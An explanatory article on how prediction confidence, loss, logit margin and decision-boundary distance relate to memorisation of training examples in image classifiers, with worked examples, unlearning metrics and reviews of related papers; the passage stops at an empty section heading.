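# Prediction confidence and margin to the decision boundary as measures of how deeply a model has learned a training example

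## What confidence, loss and margin measure, and what it means to have learned an example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on examples whose correct class, the label, is known. After training, the probability the network gives to an example's label is its prediction confidence on that example. The example's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Both measures take little compute, and researchers use them to estimate how deeply the network has learned an example.

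These measures matter most when someone wants to remove data from a trained model. A user may ask a company to delete a photograph, or an engineer may discover that some labels are wrong. Training a new model without the data solves the problem but can take as much computation as the original training, so it would help to know in advance which examples have strongly affected the model. Researchers disagree on how to tell. Some take low confidence as a sign that the network has memorised an example, while others take high confidence as a sign that it has learned the example thoroughly. A third group holds that neither conclusion is safe without comparing the network to one trained without the example. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "learned", which covers several different facts about a network.

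### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network scores a photograph 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

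Confidence is the probability that the network gives to the example's training label. If the photograph's label is "cat", the confidence is 0.844. Some papers instead use the word for the highest probability over all classes, which *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) calls max confidence. Loss is the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the confidence, and training tries to reduce it. The logit margin is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class, and it is positive exactly when the network predicts the label. Logit-scaled confidence is log(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the confidence. The table gives all four measures for the photograph, both with the correct label and as if an annotator had mislabelled it "dog".

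| Quantity | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.844 | 0.114 |
| Loss | 0.170 | 2.170 |
| Logit margin | 2 | −2 |
| Logit-scaled confidence | 1.69 | −2.05 |

Max confidence is 0.844 in both columns because it does not depend on the label. Confidence in the label will therefore reveal a mislabelled example that the network has not fitted, but max confidence will not.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, used logit-scaled confidence for attacks that decide from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. They chose it because they wanted to fit bell curves to the values that many networks give to one example. Logit-scaled confidences come close to a bell curve, while losses do not, and neither do raw confidences, which crowd near 0 and 1. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with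 Neighbors* (2026) gives the same reason for treating logit-scaled confidence as a standard score.

Within a single model, confidence, loss and logit-scaled confidence always put examples in the same order, since each is a fixed function of the others. The logit margin can give a different order. Carlini and colleagues show that logit-scaled confidence equals the labelled score minus a smooth version of the maximum over the other scores, while the logit margin subtracts the maximum itself. The smooth version is always larger because it counts every rival class. In the example it is 2.31, and the maximum is 2. A second photograph with the scores 4, 1.9 and 1.9 has a logit margin of 2.1, larger than the first photograph's, but its confidence is lower, at 0.803, because two equally strong rivals share the remaining probability. With three classes, the gap between margin and logit-scaled confidence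 cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7. With a thousand classes it can reach 6.9, so which of the two a study reports may matter much more.

### Two distances to the decision boundary

The logit margin is a difference between outputs, but its name makes it easy to mistake for a distance. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) therefore uses "margin" only for a distance in input space. For images, this space has one dimension for every pixel value, so each image is a point in it, and the decision boundary divides it into regions. An image's input-space distance is the size of the smallest change to its pixels that changes the predicted class.

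No practical method computes the exact distance from an example to a deep network's decision boundary, so researchers search for short steps that change the predicted class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its search on the case of two classes separated by a flat boundary, where the distance can be computed exactly. If the score is *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and its sign decides the class, the distance is |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖, and the shortest step is perpendicular to the boundary. For a curved boundary, DeepFool replaces the network with a flat approximation around the current point, steps to the approximate boundary, and repeats until the class changes. With many classes, it divides the gap in scores between the original class and each rival by the length of the difference between their score gradients, then moves towards the rival with the smallest ratio. Finally,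 it lengthens the total step by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

DeepFool's search is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the shortest step. Any step that changes the class is at least as long as the true distance to the boundary, so the length DeepFool finds is an upper limit on that distance. Some methods give tighter limits than others. On GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's steps averaged 0.19% of the length of the image (treated as a vector), while those of a one-step method that takes less computation averaged 4.7%, about 25 times as long.

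The other distance belongs to the last layer. The layer before it turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. In the space of features, the boundary between any two classes is therefore flat, and the distance has an exact formula. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give it as

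$$d = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{z_i - z_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

where *i* is the predicted class, *z* stands for the scores and *w* for the weight vectors of the classes. Studies do not always use this version. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measure boundary distance both with DeepFool and in the last layer, but their last-layer formula divides one class's score by the length of that class's own weight vector. That gives the distance to the surface where a single score is zero, which is generally not the surface where two classes tie.

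A large logit margin need not mean a large distance to the boundary, because the distance also depends on how far apart the classes' weight vectors are. In the photograph with scores 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, suppose the weight vectors for cat and dog lie 1 unit apart and those for cat and fox 3 units apart. The distance to the dog boundary is (4−2)/1 = 2, and the distance to the fox boundary is (4−1)/3 = 1. The fox boundary is nearer even though fox is the least likely class, and the logit margin does not reflect this because it uses only the cat and dog scores. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that the logit margin is proportional to the last-layer distance if all the weight vectors are equally far apart.

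Even a correct last-layer distance may disagree with the input-space distance, because the earlier layers can stretch some parts of the input space and squeeze others. Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well the logit margin stands in for the input-space distance in 32 networks trained to resist tiny input changes. For each network, they ranked 10,000 test images by logit margin and by estimated input distance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Thirty networks scored between 0.68 and 0.85, but the other two scored 0.43 and 0.28 despite respectable accuracy. These results suggest that the logit margin is usually a reasonable substitute on unseen images in networks trained this way, but that may not hold for training examples in ordinary networks. In ordinary networks, nearly every image is very close to the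 boundary in input space, and Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that input distances mean much there.

### Why confidence crowds near 1

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, however high the labelled class's score, so training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between scores long after the network classifies an example correctly. One way to widen all the gaps at once is to scale up the weights and constants of the last layer. The next table shows the results for the cat photograph when these are multiplied by 2, 4 and 8 and the rest of the network is unchanged.

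| Multiplier | Confidence | Loss | Logit-scaled confidence | Logit margin | Last-layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 1.69 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.021 | 3.87 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.99966 | 0.00034 | 7.98 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 | 16.00 | 16 | 1 |

Confidence rises quickly and then levels off near 1. The logit margin and the logit-scaled confidence keep growing, so they can still separate examples whose confidences all round to 1. The distance to the decision boundary does not change, because the scores and the weight vectors grow in proportion and the boundary stays where it was. A rise in confidence over training may therefore reflect a change of scale as much as any change in how the network separates the classes.

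Networks commonly fit their whole training set. The image classifiers that Carlini and colleagues trained reached 100% accuracy on their training data, while accuracy on new images was 90% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 65% on ImageNet and 60% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes). In such a network, we learn almost nothing about a particular training example from the fact that it is predicted correctly, and the confidences differ mostly in their later decimal places. Computers may also round a confidence to exactly 1, which makes log(*p*/(1−*p*)) impossible to compute. Carlini and colleagues got more stable values by adding up the probabilities of the other classes directly, and they recommend the logit margin where the raw scores are available.

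Very long training may also gradually remove information from the features. Ngnawé and colleagues discuss neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class converge towards a single point. If the collapse were complete, every example in a class would have the same last-layer distance. In practice it is incomplete, and they suggest that the small remaining deviations carry the information about distance.

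One remedy for saturation is to measure confidence throughout training instead of only at the end. Mean confidence over training is the confidence on an example averaged over all epochs, or passes through the training data. Suppose a network trained for 100 epochs ends with a confidence of about 1 on each of two photographs. It learns one after 5 epochs and the other after 80, and its confidence on each is 0.1 until then. The final confidences are the same, but the means are about 0.96 and 0.28. Mean confidence therefore largely measures how early the network learned the example.

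*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) suggests a reason why learning speed should be informative. Examples that resemble many others push the network's weights in similar directions, so the network learns them together and quickly. It learns an unusual example more slowly because few others push the weights the same way. The paper also found that running averages were steadier than values from a single epoch. Besides confidence, researchers average max confidence, the entropy of the probabilities (how evenly they spread over the classes) and correctness, scored as 0 or 1. All of these averages require values recorded during training, which cannot be recovered from the finished model alone.

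### Three meanings of "deeply learned"

Saying that a network has deeply learned a photograph can mean that it classifies the photograph with high certainty. Confidence, loss and margin measure this certainty, and all three can be computed from one pass through one model.

Having learned a photograph can also mean that the network depends on it, and would get it wrong if it had never trained on it. Researchers call the effect that training on an example has on the prediction for that same example its self-influence. This is a difference between training with the example and training without it, so a single model doesn't show it. The network will typically be confident about an ordinary picture of a cat but depend on it very little, since it learns the same thing from thousands of other cats. It may be just as confident about a dog that an annotator has labelled "cat", but that answer comes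 entirely from training on that one example.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and, for individual images, plotted the losses of networks that had trained on the image separately from those of networks that had not. Some images had a very low loss when they were in the training set and a high loss when held out. Others were reasonably predictable from the rest of the data but still had a noticeable loss after training. These results suggest that how easily a network fits an image is separate from how much the image stands out from the others.

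The remaining meaning is that the photograph shapes what the network does with other inputs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this cross-influence and defines it as the effect of one training example on the model's prediction for one test example. The oldest illustrations come from fitting straight lines. In one that the paper reproduces, the data follow the line *y* = 2*x* except for a stray point at *x* = 5, *y* = 1.2, which pulls the fitted line so far that it predicts all the training values poorly. Statisticians use the term leverage for how far one example can move a model along its own input direction because few other examples constrain that direction. A confident prediction on an example doesn't show whether that example has high or low leverage.

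### The memorisation score

The standard measure of dependence is the memorisation score. Vitaly Feldman proposed it in 2019, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, worked out how to estimate it. For a training algorithm *A*, a training set *S* and an example *i* with input *x*ᵢ and label *y*ᵢ,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

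The first term is the chance that a network *h* trained on all the data classifies the example correctly, and the second is the same chance after removing the example from the data. The chance is over randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If networks classify a typical cat correctly 100% of the time when trained with it and 99% without it, its score is 0.01. If they predict a mislabelled dog's given label 100% of the time with it and 3% without it, its score is 0.97. An image that networks often fail to fit, classifying it correctly 40% of the time with it and 35% without it, scores 0.05, so an example can have both low confidence and low memorisation. Because the score counts correct answers and not probabilities, an example also scores 0 if removing it lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.6.

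The second term is the held-out accuracy of the example. Jiang and colleagues average it over training sets that hold from 10% to 90% of the data and call the result the consistency score, or C-score. Computing the C-score requires retraining many models, so some papers use mean confidence over training in its place and call it the C-score proxy, or C-proxy. Networks fit nearly everything they train on, so the first term is usually close to 1 and the memorisation score is roughly 1 minus the held-out accuracy.

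Computing the score literally would mean leaving out each example in turn and retraining many times. For 50,000 examples and an error below 0.1, Feldman and Zhang put the cost at millions of training runs. Their way around it is to let every network serve as evidence about every example:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each holding 70% of it.
2. Train one network on each subset.
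3. For each example, take the share of networks that classify it correctly among those that trained on it, and subtract the same share among those that did not.

They trained 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have seen any given example and about 1,200 have not. Their bound then puts the typical error at no more than about 0.035, or about 0.05 with 2,000 networks. The estimate describes dependence in networks trained on 70% of the data, which is close but not identical to the original definition. Training on a larger share would bring it closer but leave fewer networks that had not seen each example.

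Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut in which they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on the random subsets. With the shortcut, they identified 38 examples with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 with the full procedure. Most of the memorisation had evidently happened in the earlier layers, which had already moved the memorised examples close to others of their class. A memorised example may therefore be at an ordinary distance from the last-layer boundary.

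Cross-influence uses the same formula, except that *h* classifies a different example from the one removed, so the memorisation score is an example's influence on itself. Both scores are calculated by removing one example at a time, which can mislead when examples are related. If a training set contains two near-identical photographs, the network can still learn from one when the other is deleted, so each may score close to 0 even though the network would misclassify both if both were deleted. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of related examples is often much larger than the sum of their individual effects. This matters for deletion, which usually involves many examples.

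### Unlearning and the tug-of-war score

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain training examples, called the forget set, had never been used. The remaining examples form the retain set, and the standard of comparison is the retrained model, trained from scratch on the retain set only. Because two runs of the same training never give quite the same weights, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, compare distributions of models. An unlearning method succeeds to the extent that the distribution it produces matches the one that retraining produces. For neural networks, the only known methods that achieve an exact match retrain at least part of the system, so most research concerns approximate methods and how to grade them.

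For grading, Zhao and colleagues introduced the tug-of-war score, named for the pull between forgetting some data and preserving performance on the rest:

$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})\,(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})\,(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$$

The three Δs are the absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and unseen test data, respectively. A score of 1 means the two models' accuracies match on all three. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) uses the same formula for a newer family of image networks, alongside a variant that replaces forget-set accuracy with the result of a membership inference test.

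Suppose the retrained model classifies 70% of the forget set correctly. An unlearning method that reaches 74% on that set, and differs from the retrained model by 2 points on the retain set and 1 point on the test data, scores 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.93. A method that reduces forget-set accuracy to zero scores at most 0.30, because a model that had never seen those examples would still get most of them right. The original model, left untouched with 100% accuracy on the forget set, scores up to 0.70. If the forget set contained only typical examples and the retrained model classified 98% of them correctly, the untouched model would score up to 0.98. This is why Zhao and colleagues describe unlearning as unnecessary or trivial for examples that the model has hardly memorised. The score compares only overall accuracies, so two models can match on it while misclassifying different photographs.

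## The view that low confidence and a small margin mark memorised examples

Low confidence can be read as a sign of memorisation because an example that a network has to memorise is likely to end up near the decision boundary. If the rest of the training data already leads the network to the right answer on an example, the network should reach that answer easily and the example should end up far from the boundary. If the rest of the data suggests a different answer, the network has to bend the boundary around the example to fit it, and will probably bend it only slightly further than necessary. The example then lies close to the boundary, and the network would probably get it wrong if it had never trained on it. Part of this argument has been proved for one kind of classifier.

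### Support vectors

A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed so that the closest training examples are as far from it as possible. These closest examples are the support vectors. As Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, explain, the solution is a weighted sum of the training examples:

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

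Here *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the weight α is zero for every example that isn't a support vector. Deleting any or all of the zero-weight examples therefore leaves the boundary unchanged.

Suppose each of six animals is described by a single number. The cats are at 0, 1 and 5, and the dogs are at 7, 8 and 10. The boundary lies at 6, halfway between the nearest cat and the nearest dog, so the support vectors are the cat at 5 and the dog at 7. The table shows the effect of deleting each animal in turn and refitting the classifier.

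| Deleted animal | Distance to the original boundary | New boundary | Correct without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at 0 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Cat at 1 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Cat at 5 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Dog at 7 | 1 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Dog at 8 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Dog at 10 | 4 | 6 | Yes |

The leave-one-out error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong when it trains without them, one at a time. Here it is one in six. Only support vectors can contribute to it, because removing any other example doesn't move the boundary, and that example was already on the correct side. The leave-one-out error is therefore never larger than the share of support vectors, here two in six. Hsu and colleagues describe classical results that use this kind of reasoning to show that a support vector machine with few support vectors will make few errors on new data.

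Fitting a support vector machine involves no randomness, so the memorisation score of the cat at 5 is 1 and every other animal's score is 0. The cat at 5 and the dog at 7 are equally close to the boundary, but only the cat would be misclassified if it were left out of the training set. In this setting, an example with a large margin cannot be memorised, but one with a small margin may or may not be.

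### From support vectors to networks

An example's loss has less effect on a neural network's weights as the network fits the example, although no formula gives most examples a weight of exactly zero. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's score is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the label. For the cat photograph with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the gradient is −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. If an annotator had labelled the photograph "dog", the gradient would be 0.844 for cat, −0.886 for dog and 0.042 for fox, so a training step would push the labelled class's score almost six times as hard. At a confidence of 0.999 in the labelled class, the size of that class's gradient falls to 0.001. An example's full effect on the network also depends on its leverage.

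Late in training, the differences between examples' gradients become extreme. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies logistic regression, in effect a single-layer network, on data that a flat boundary can separate. No finite set of weights minimises the loss on such data, so the weights keep growing, but their direction converges to that of the support vector machine. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the gradient from the closer one is about 2.3 times as large. If the weights then grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary have any real effect on its direction.

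This convergence is very slow, because the direction improves only logarithmically as the loss improves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights in late training as mostly growing while their direction slowly rotates towards the maximum margin.

A theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky extends the result to some deeper networks, and *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) builds on that theorem. It covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, and it assumes training in infinitesimally small steps. Once the loss is low enough, the direction of the weights converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. The weights are then again a sum with one term per training example, and the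 term is zero for every example whose margin is larger than the minimum.

If someone deletes an example beyond the minimum margin, the trained network therefore still satisfies the conditions for the remaining data. For a support vector machine, only one solution satisfies them, so retraining without the example would give the same solution. A non-linear network can have many such solutions, and retraining may lead to a different one. The argument therefore shows that training without the example could have produced the same network, but not that it would have.

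Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) tried the deletion in *Distribution of Classification Margins*. They trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 until the networks classified every image correctly, then discarded all but the 200 images with the smallest margins and continued training. With a suitable learning rate and batch size, test accuracy fell by as little as 0.18% for a small convolutional network and 0.11% for a larger one. This resembles the behaviour of a support vector machine, but both networks had already learned from the other 49,800 images, so the experiment shows only that large-margin images contribute little to the last stage of training.

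### Why rare examples should end up near the boundary

Margin maximisation suggests why a network should depend on the examples nearest its boundary, but not which examples those will be. To explain which ones, proponents of this view use Feldman's long-tail argument, which Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) summarise in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*. Natural datasets contain some large groups of similar examples and many small groups, some with perhaps only one or two members. The network has to memorise an example from a tiny group because it can't infer the label from the rest of the training data. New data will also contain members of the small groups, so a network that doesn't memorise the few examples it has of them will make avoidable errors. On this account, learning well from such data requires memorisation.

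Liu and colleagues also tested the idea that a network learns unusual examples slowly because few other examples change its weights in the same way. They gave random labels to 20,000 images of handwritten digits, trained a small network on the whole set, and compared the gradients of individual images. The gradients of correctly labelled images were much more alike than those of randomly labelled ones, as this idea predicts. Accuracy on new images peaked at around epoch 20, when the network had fitted the real labels but barely begun to fit the random ones. Both kinds of image affected the weights from the start, though. On average, a randomly labelled image contributed more to each weight update than a correctly labelled one, as we'd expect if poorly fitted examples have the largest gradients.

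In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur linked slow learning to small margins using a measure called prediction depth. At each layer of a trained network, they classified an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar features. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer. Images with a high prediction depth tended to look confusing or to have the wrong label. They also had smaller margins on average, both between the output scores and in input space, and the network tended to learn them later in training. The pattern held across three network designs and four datasets. However, when the researchers deliberately reduced a network's output margins, the votes consistently matched its final answers only in the last layers. Prediction depth therefore depends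 on how a network was trained as well as how difficult the image is.

### The consistency score and mean confidence

Testing whether late-fitted examples are the ones with little support from the rest of the data requires a measure of that support. The consistency score of Jiang and colleagues, which averages an example's held-out accuracy over training sets of different sizes, provides one. The held-out accuracy of a model *f*, as a function of the number *n* of training examples, is the consistency profile:

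$$C_n(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{|D|=n}\big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D \setminus \{(x,y)\}) = y\big)\big]$$

An ordinary chair should have a high score because a model can recognise it after seeing only a few others. An elaborate throne needs far more examples, and may stay hard to recognise even then. Averaging over the training-set size *n* spreads the scores out, because at any single size many of them are close to 0 or 1.

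Jiang and colleagues calculated that estimating the profile directly for CIFAR-10 would require more than two trillion models. By reusing models as Feldman and Zhang did, they reduced this to 2,000 training subsets for each of nine sizes. For ImageNet they had enough compute for only one size, 70% of the data.

Some images had a very low chance of being classified correctly even when models trained on 90% of the data, occasionally lower than random guessing. More data made some ambiguous images harder to classify, because general patterns in the data led the models to the wrong class. The argument from rarity applies most clearly to these images. If a network classifies one of them correctly after training, that is almost certainly because the image was in its training set.

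Even the reduced procedure takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for a substitute that needs only one model. Distances between images in pixel space had almost no relation to the score. Measures of learning speed worked much better, and the best of them, mean confidence over training, closely matched the ranking by consistency score on CIFAR-10. The match isn't guaranteed, because the consistency score concerns examples a model has never seen, while mean confidence concerns examples it is training on. A plausible explanation is that, early in training, few updates have used an example's own gradient, so the network's confidence on it mostly reflects what the network has learned from other examples.

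In another test the researchers gave random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10's training images, then picked out the quarter of the training set with the lowest mean confidence. This low-confidence group contained more than 95% of the relabelled images. Ranking by mean accuracy over training worked about as well.

A low consistency score doesn't show whether a network would be better off without the example. On a dataset of house-number photographs, removing the images with the lowest scores improved accuracy at first. After about 10,000 removals, accuracy began to fall, because most of the mislabelled images were gone and rare but correct ones were being removed too. Feldman's argument predicts this.

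### Loss summed over training

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) gave the idea a mathematical basis in *Towards Memorization Estimation*. Their measure, cumulative sample loss, is the sum of an example's loss over all of training. For the two photographs learned after 5 and 80 epochs, each epoch at a confidence of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, so the totals are about 12 and 184. Cumulative loss resembles mean confidence but gives more weight to very bad predictions. An epoch at a confidence of 0.01 adds twice as much loss as one at 0.1, but the two have nearly the same effect on mean confidence.

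The theory connects this sum to the memorisation score in four steps:

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is never larger than a constant times the gradient with respect to the weights. Training that shrinks the second therefore also shrinks the first.
2. An example's learning time is the first step at which the running average of its squared image gradient falls below a threshold.
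3. The average memorisation score of a group of examples is at most a constant times the group's average learning time, plus a term for the stability of the training method.
4. The same constant times the average learning time is at most the group's average cumulative loss, after a shift and a rescaling.

Combining the last two steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mem}] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSL}] + \beta - \xi}{L}$$

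where CSL is the cumulative loss, *L* is the largest possible loss, and ξ is an offset that puts the sum on the right scale. The stability constant β is the most that deleting any one training example can change the loss. The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, that the random batches used in training give gradients that are right on average, and that the gradients are not too large or noisy. Cross-entropy has no largest value, so the researchers adapt the result for it separately.

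The theorem sets an upper limit on memorisation, so a group with a low cumulative loss can't be heavily memorised on average. But an image can have a high cumulative loss and little memorisation if networks usually fail to fit it whether or not they train on it. The theorem also concerns averages over groups, so it doesn't rank individual examples.

The stability assumption is the hardest to accept for the examples that matter most here. Suppose a mislabelled image has a loss near 0 when it is in the training set and 3.5 when it isn't. Then β must be at least 3.5, and since a memorisation score cannot exceed 1, a limit that includes such a large term may exclude nothing. Ravikumar and colleagues show that β can be dropped if, on average, an untrained network has at least as high a loss on the examples as a trained network that never saw them. This condition is easy to satisfy for ordinary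 images but can fail for a mislabelled one, since an untrained network choosing among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, which is less than 3.5. The theory therefore best supports the claim that quickly learned examples are *not* memorised.

The experiments suggest that the relationship is closer than the theorem requires. When the researchers grouped images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the relationship between average cumulative loss and average memorisation score was nearly linear. Cumulative loss also tracked memorisation better than loss at the end of training. On CIFAR-100 they measured input-space distance as well, and the more memorised images needed smaller changes to flip the network's prediction. These results support the claim about margins as well as the one about confidence.

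### The margins of mislabelled and corrupted images

Mislabelled images test the claim about margins more directly, because a network that has fitted them has almost certainly memorised them. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, corrupted 20% of the training images of handwritten digits and 10% of those in CIFAR-10, changing the labels in some training sets and, in others, keeping the labels but replacing the images with random noise. They trained networks of many sizes, almost all large enough to fit nearly every training example. For 10,000 training images per dataset, they used an optimisation method to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary, which gave more precise distances than the usual shortcuts. This took nearly nine million searches for each of the two image collections.

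Both kinds of corrupted example had clearly smaller margins on average than the clean examples in the same network. Larger networks had larger margins for every kind of example, but the gap remained. This supports the view that when a network fits an example that conflicts with the rest of the data, the example ends up near the decision boundary.

The two kinds of corruption seem to produce small margins for different reasons. A mislabelled digit often lies close to correctly labelled digits of its true class, so the boundary has to pass between them. An example's margin can't exceed its distance to the nearest example with a different label, and the researchers found that changing labels sharply reduced this distance for many images. In the digit networks, the mislabelled and clean images with the smallest margins tended to be close to each other, but this was less clear on CIFAR-10.

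Noise images in the digit dataset were very far from everything else, so crowding can't explain their small margins. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that training does little to push the boundary further from such isolated points once the network classifies them correctly. They say they have less evidence for this explanation than for the first.

In networks trained with wrong labels, the margins of correctly labelled images also shrank, because some of them had acquired a mislabelled neighbour. Picking out small-margin examples would therefore select some of these correctly labelled images along with the mislabelled ones. Noise images hardly affected the digit networks' accuracy on new data, whereas wrong labels reduced it, so two sets of examples may both have small margins but affect the rest of the network's behaviour very differently.

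### When all the margins are equal

The main objection to this view is that margins may stop distinguishing examples. The support vector argument is informative when only a few examples are support vectors, but in high dimensions most examples can be. Hsu and colleagues quote an earlier calculation by Buhot and Gordon for random data that a flat boundary can separate. About 1% of the examples are support vectors when there are 100 times as many examples as dimensions, rising to about 99.8% when there are ten times as many dimensions as examples.

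With enough dimensions, every example becomes a support vector and all the margins are exactly equal. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that this requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than the number of examples, *n*. For one standard kind of random data, the change is sharp and comes at around 2*n* log *n* dimensions, or about 1.1 million for 50,000 examples. Large networks can have more weights than that, though it's unclear how well the result for random data applies to them.

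Examples with equal margins can differ in whether a model must train on them to classify them correctly. Suppose two cats have the features (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and a dog has the features (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The cats share their first feature, and the dog shares nothing with either. With a boundary through the origin, the support vector machine has the weights (2/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/2, −1/2). These give each cat a score of 1 and the dog a score of −1, so all three are equally far from the boundary. If we delete one cat and fit again, its score is 1/2, and the classifier still gets it right because of the feature it shares with the other cat. If we delete the dog instead, its score is 0, and the classifier does no better than chance on it.

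Hsu and colleagues give a condition that explains the example. All examples are support vectors exactly when, for each one, the simplest fit to the others gives it a score below 1 in the direction of its label. A score of 1/2 meets this condition, and so do scores of 0 and −1. In high dimensions, being a support vector is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would get the example wrong without it. When every example is a support vector, the bound on the leave-one-out error is 100% and so useless, even though such classifiers can still do well on new data.

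Neural collapse may bring deep networks to a similar state, in which all the margins are equal. Banburski and colleagues discuss a theory in which this eventually happens if training uses random batches, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) and weight decay (which keeps the weights small). Their measurements only partly support this. The margins did become more even over time with both batch normalisation and weight decay, and this was not apparent without either one. But after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 the distribution was still far from flat, and some images had clearly smaller or larger margins than the rest. Ordinary training seems to stop well short of equal margins.

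The usual reply is that the model still learns some examples before others, even if their final margins converge. For example, suppose we train logistic regression on the two cats and the dog in very small steps, starting from weights of zero. Both cats' gradients increase each cat's margin, while only the dog's own gradient increases its margin. The dog therefore takes exactly one and a half times as long as the cats to reach any given confidence.

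| Training time | Cats' margin | Dog's margin | Cats' margin ÷ dog's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.79 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.90 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 1.05 |

The ratio of the margins approaches 1, and the final confidences are 0.9997 and 0.9995, which few people would treat as different. A record of confidence during training still shows the dog's confidence lagging behind. This is a good reason to prefer mean confidence or cumulative loss to a measurement of the finished model.

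Other results from Banburski and colleagues limit the reply. They trained two networks on the same 10,000 photographs of cars and birds from different random starting weights, and found that only about 60% of the 200 smallest-margin images were the same in both. The overlap would be 2% by chance, so which images have the smallest margins depends heavily on the images themselves, but also on the starting weights. Only 40% of the images that ended up with the smallest margins were already in that group when the network first classified everything correctly. Before that stage, the researchers couldn't tell from the margins which images would end up nearest the boundary.

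These findings are evidence against using early training to predict a network's final margins, but weaker evidence against using it to predict the effect of retraining without an example. Jiang and colleagues found that consistency scores computed with different convolutional networks ranked CIFAR-10 images in nearly the same order. So although the images closest to the boundary vary from run to run, how much support an image gets from the rest of the data seems fairly stable, at least among similar networks.

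## The view that high confidence and low loss mark deeply learned examples

The support vector argument compares training examples with one another, while the opposite view starts by comparing them with examples the network has never seen. Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so as a group they have higher confidence and larger margins than new examples of the same kind. On this view, training has fitted the examples with the lowest loss most thoroughly, and they should be the hardest to remove.

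### What training does to an example's own loss

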